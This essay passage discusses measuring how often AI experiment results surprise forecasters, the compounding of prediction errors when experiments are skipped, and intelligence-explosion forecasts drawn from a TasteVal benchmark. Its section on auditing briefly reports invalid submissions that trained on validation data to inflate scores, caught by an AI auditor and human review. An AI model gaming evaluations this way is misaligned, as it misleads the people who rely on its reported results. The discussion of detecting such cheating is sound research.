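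Failed ideas can also look more surprising than they were. Capsule networks look like a big disappointment partly because Geoffrey Hinton promoted them, but most other researchers may never have expected them to replace ordinary image networks.

A survey of the whole field avoids this problem, but such surveys are rare. Guesses about what colleagues think are a poor substitute, since the language researchers surveyed in 2022 greatly overestimated their peers' faith in scaling.

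People who record forecasts differ from those who don't. The AI Digest's respondents, for example, were unusually bullish about AI. Superforecasters have good general records but may know little about a specialised training method. Researchers at leading companies may know the most but be unable to share it publicly. These differences don't all bias the measured rate of surprise in the same direction, so no simple increase or decrease can correct for them.

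Tournament organisers also have little reason to ask whether a routine change to the step size will slightly improve a model. So even perfect tournament records would give the rate of surprises among tournament questions, not among experiments in general.

### How to measure the true rate

An unbiased rate would require a random sample of planned experiments, probabilities recorded before the experiments begin, and a report of every outcome.

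Several laboratories would list all the experiments their researchers were considering, using the same rule for what counts as an experiment. The lists would have to include experiments that researchers were inclined to skip because the answer seemed obvious, since predictions are most likely to replace these. A computer would then choose some of the listed experiments at random.

Before each experiment, forecasters would divide all possible results into ranges and give each range a probability. The people who proposed the experiment and a random selection of other specialists should forecast separately. The laboratories would then run every experiment in the sample. Failed runs would need their own category, as in *Natural Ungrokking*, where an unscoreable prediction counted as neither a pass nor a failure. Repeating some experiments with different random seeds would show how many surprises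 were due to chance.

Outsiders would also need to check the work, because preregistration doesn't prove that researchers followed their plan. If AI agents ran the experiments, the checks would have to cover cheating. In *TasteVal*, an AI auditor examined every submission, and people confirmed the cases it flagged before discarding them. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on validation data, which can make an ordinary method look surprisingly good.

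The simplest measure would be the share of results to which forecasters had given less than, say, 5%. But some unlikely results should occur even if the forecasts are perfect, so a second measure should subtract the surprise that the forecasters expected:

excess surprise = average of (actual surprisal − expected surprisal)

For well-calibrated forecasters, the difference between actual and expected surprisal averages about zero over many experiments. Suppose instead that forecasters give one of two outcomes a 90% probability every time, but the other occurs in 20% of cases. Their expected surprisal is 0.47 bits per experiment and their actual average is 0.79 bits, an excess of 0.32 bits.

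The sample would have to be large. If 2% of results are surprising, a sample of 100 experiments has a 13% chance of containing no surprises. With 1,000 experiments, the 95% interval would run from roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. A thousand short runs on one chip each are affordable, but a thousand full pretraining runs of a leading model are not. A rate measured on the short runs might not apply to the full ones.

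No existing dataset in deep learning meets all three requirements. Outside the field, even DellaVigna and Vivalt's large collection of social-science forecasts lacked results for about a third of the projects. The prediction tests built from published papers have the same selection bias as those papers.

*TasteVal* avoids that filter because its logs cover each experiment that a person or model ordered during an attempt, including those that didn't help. The paper notes that most other tests of research judgement are retrospective, ranking finished papers or matching ideas with later influential ones. But *TasteVal*'s designers wrote the eight tasks themselves and chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked results. Its forecasts are also single scores without probabilities, and all came from models.

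With fairly little effort, a large laboratory could collect better data on how often results surprise its researchers. Its software already keeps a queue of planned training runs, and could prompt researchers to enter a few probabilities for the results before a randomly chosen share of those runs start. To cover experiments that researchers would otherwise skip, the laboratory would also have to run some that never reached the queue. It could then publish the overall rate of surprises without revealing any of the experiments.

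## How prediction errors add up when experiments are not run

A researcher can use predictions to decide which experiments to run first, or can skip the experiments and treat the predictions as results. Skipping them is riskier because later decisions then depend on untested predictions.

The best model that Bansal and colleagues tested correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower a program's score 82% of the time. Suppose each step of a project relies on one such prediction, and the errors are independent. The chance that all n predictions are right is 0.82ⁿ, which falls quickly:

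| Accuracy per prediction | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

At 82% accuracy, a team gets between four and five predictions right, on average, before its first mistake. It would need 93% accuracy to have an even chance of getting ten right in a row.

These figures are calculations rather than experimental results, because Bansal and colleagues left predictions about sequences of ideas to future work. The 82% also comes from an unusual mix of ideas, since the team had asked for half of them to make the score worse. A real project mostly tries things that its researchers expect to help. When the team asked for improvements, the changes proposed by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 raised the score 88% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. If a project adopted five of Astra's ideas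 without testing them, the chance that all five helped would be about 9%.

### When errors cluster

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a forecaster applies the same beliefs to many questions. In the 36 pairs of training runs described earlier, for example, one wrong belief about freezing part of a network could have led a forecaster to predict every pair incorrectly. Similarly, several laboratories relied on the same mistaken scaling law when they chose the sizes of their largest models.

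Imagine a forecaster who understands four projects out of five and is right 95% of the time in those, but misunderstands the fifth and is right only 30% of the time. The average accuracy is still 82%:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82

The chance that all ten predictions in a project are right rises from 14% to 48%, but the chance that five or more are wrong also rises, from 2% to 19%.

LeCun's argument about long answers used the same formula, but the argument failed because models learned to correct their mistakes. A project that runs no experiments is much less likely to notice its mistakes.

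Even occasional experiments help. A team could make k predictions, run one experiment that tests them all together, and run all k experiments separately only if that test fails. The average number of runs per prediction is then

1/k + (1 − 0.82ᵏ)

Robert Dorfman worked out this method in 1943 for testing pooled blood samples. With 82% accuracy, the best group size is three, and the team saves only 22% of its runs. With 98% accuracy, it can test eight predictions at a time and save 73%. If the errors cluster as in the example, the team saves 42% with 82% accuracy, because fewer groups contain a mistake.

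Real runs can also mislead, because scores vary by chance. In *TasteVal*, the most successful human experts first measured this variation and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Some prediction errors do no harm. Every model in Bansal's test was more accurate when the team excluded very small changes, which hardly matter either way. If only a third of the errors would damage later work, each step has a 94% chance of doing no damage, and the chance of ten such steps in a row is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%.

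Wrongly rejecting a good idea is harder to detect than wrongly accepting a bad one. A bad idea will probably fail when someone eventually tests it, but nobody tests an idea they have rejected. Bansal and colleagues had decided to test every idea, and only for that reason discovered that a stronger penalty on large parameters helped the dog-breed program.

### How a few surprises can carry most of the progress

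Average accuracy depends mainly on routine questions, because researchers ask so many of them and have plenty of similar results to learn from. The rare results that change a field's direction barely affect the average. In this invented example, 2% of 1,000 results are surprising, and researchers adopt the changes that turn out to be useful:

| Results | Number | Useful changes | Efficiency gain from each | Combined gain |
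|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 980 | 98 | 1% | 2.7-fold |
| Surprising | 20 | 5 | 100% | 32-fold |

Together the changes make training 85 times as efficient, and on a logarithmic scale the five surprises account for 78% of the progress. A forecaster who was right about everything except the surprises would be 98% accurate, but a laboratory that relied on this forecaster instead of running experiments would make training only 2.7 times as efficient.

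The conclusion depends on how large the surprising gains are. If each of the five improved efficiency by only 5%, they would account for 20% of the progress. The first version is plausible given the finding that a few large changes produced most of the efficiency gains in language models, though a large gain may not have surprised anyone.

Large gains may also come from places where forecasters have little data. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) raises this possibility. Computing power grew throughout the history of deep learning, so researchers could keep finding easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. Results from smaller models may give little warning of such improvements. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson sees a key disagreement over whether important improvements show up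 in small models or only with a lot of computing power.

Explanations can make surprises predictable, as they did with ungrokking, but researchers had to observe grokking before they could explain it.

Current tests provide little evidence about discoveries of this kind. In *TasteVal*, none of the final submissions from models or human experts contained a wholly new component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the models' best runs.

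### Judgement as a multiplier on computing power

People who forecast AI-driven research often treat better judgement as equivalent to more computing power. *TasteVal* defines its main measure this way. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

The same idea underlies the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines research taste as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It describes a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last because taste improves, without better coding or more computing power. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

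Suppose each doubling of capabilities makes the next one require 40% more research effort but also makes every experiment 50% more valuable. Each doubling then takes 1.4 / 1.5, or 93%, as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 days, infinitely many doublings would take 1,500 days in total, so progress would keep accelerating until it reached some physical limit. If each doubling made experiments only 30% more valuable, each would take about 8% longer than the one before.

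In this example, taste multiplies the value of experiments that researchers actually run. With no experiments there would be nothing to multiply.

More thinking between experiments may still reduce the number needed. *TasteVal* includes a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while it waited for results. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. It was 1.38 times as efficient with computing power as the ordinary version, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit. It also cost 53% more overall.

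### The case that experiments remain the limit

*You can't skip exploration* argues that even the best and fastest reasoner, with everyone's combined knowledge, would have to experiment to discover anything new. Better reasoning helps to choose experiments, but the sense of which ones will be informative comes from experience in the field. That sense goes out of date as the field changes, which happens quickly in AI. According to the essay, a perfect simulation could still replace real experiments, and an imperfect model can help people reason about them.

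Knuteson measures an experiment's worth by its expected surprisal, and this measure supports part of the argument. Suppose a laboratory is considering 100 experiments, each with two possible outcomes. A well-calibrated forecaster is 98% sure of the outcome of 80 of them and has no idea about the other 20. Each of the 80 has an expected surprisal of 0.14 bits, and each of the 20 has 1 bit. If the laboratory skips the 80, it avoids 80% of the runs but loses only 36% of the expected information. It can then work five times as fast, but it can't speed up further by skipping experiments until the forecaster learns to predict some of the remaining 20. The forecaster will also probably be wrong about one or two of the skipped experiments.

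Davidson examines the objection at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives the sceptic's view as "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works", and then considers a version from economics:

Y = [ ½K^ρ + ½L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking, all relative to today's levels. The number ρ describes how well thinking can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and computing power stays at today's level (K = 1), Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much thinking AI systems do. Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. At −0.4, an estimate for US manufacturing, software progress could be at most about 6 times as fast as today. The limit is 32 times at −0.2 and about 100 times at −0.15.

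Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The industrial estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. AI researchers could also run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them earlier, and more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. He notes that in the extreme case, enough AI researchers could work through a network's arithmetic themselves instead of running the experiment. This would never be practical, and AI systems also run on chips, so they would use far more computing power than the experiment itself.

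Sceptics can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that greater efficiency does not provide more of these. Davidson answers that progress has not slowed even though the world can now run far fewer such experiments than ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. This is good evidence that progress does not need a fixed number of near-frontier runs, but weaker evidence about a world with fixed hardware. Total computing power grew enormously over those ten years, and each record-sized run was an experiment at a new scale.

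Data from AI companies have not settled whether thinking and computing power can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from four leading laboratories. Thinking and computing power are substitutes in one model, but not in the one that accounts for the growing size of frontier models.

Forecasters also estimate how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Software progress on fixed hardware can accelerate only if this number is above 1. Eth and Davidson first estimate it at roughly 1 to 4, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* corrects more heavily for limited computing power, which reduces its estimate to about a third of its original value, below 1. It proposes randomly varying researchers'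 computing budgets to test the assumptions directly.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

### Putting measured taste into the AI Futures Model

*TasteVal* shows how much the forecasts depend on how fast taste improves. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, this is one doubling for every 4.6 points. The parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo was using in August 2026 implied one for about every 8 points. *TasteVal* reports what happened in 10,000 simulations when the faster rate replaced his:

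| Outcome | Kokotajlo's parameters | With *TasteVal*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

The paper calls these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues and that skills *TasteVal* did not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast. They also assume the same rate in frontier research, which uses far more chips and seldom has such quick, clear scores. When the team hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so messier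 tasks may lower the multiplier without slowing its growth. The paper also gives reasons it might underestimate progress: the best model cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts, and companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill.

The estimate of 4.6 points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8. A value of 8.8 would make a taste-only singularity slightly less likely than Kokotajlo's parameters do. The models' final scores, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

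Many of the AI Futures Model's parameters are intuitive guesses, according to its developers. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that he trusted the model less on the speed of an intelligence explosion than on when AI would reach earlier milestones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated the model to include the time needed to train new AI models with each software improvement, which made very fast explosions less likely. In November the group moved its forecasts earlier, so the dates in the table are out of date.

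*TasteVal* also applied its rate to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, software progress sustains itself under most of the model's plausible assumptions. If a third of the money goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.
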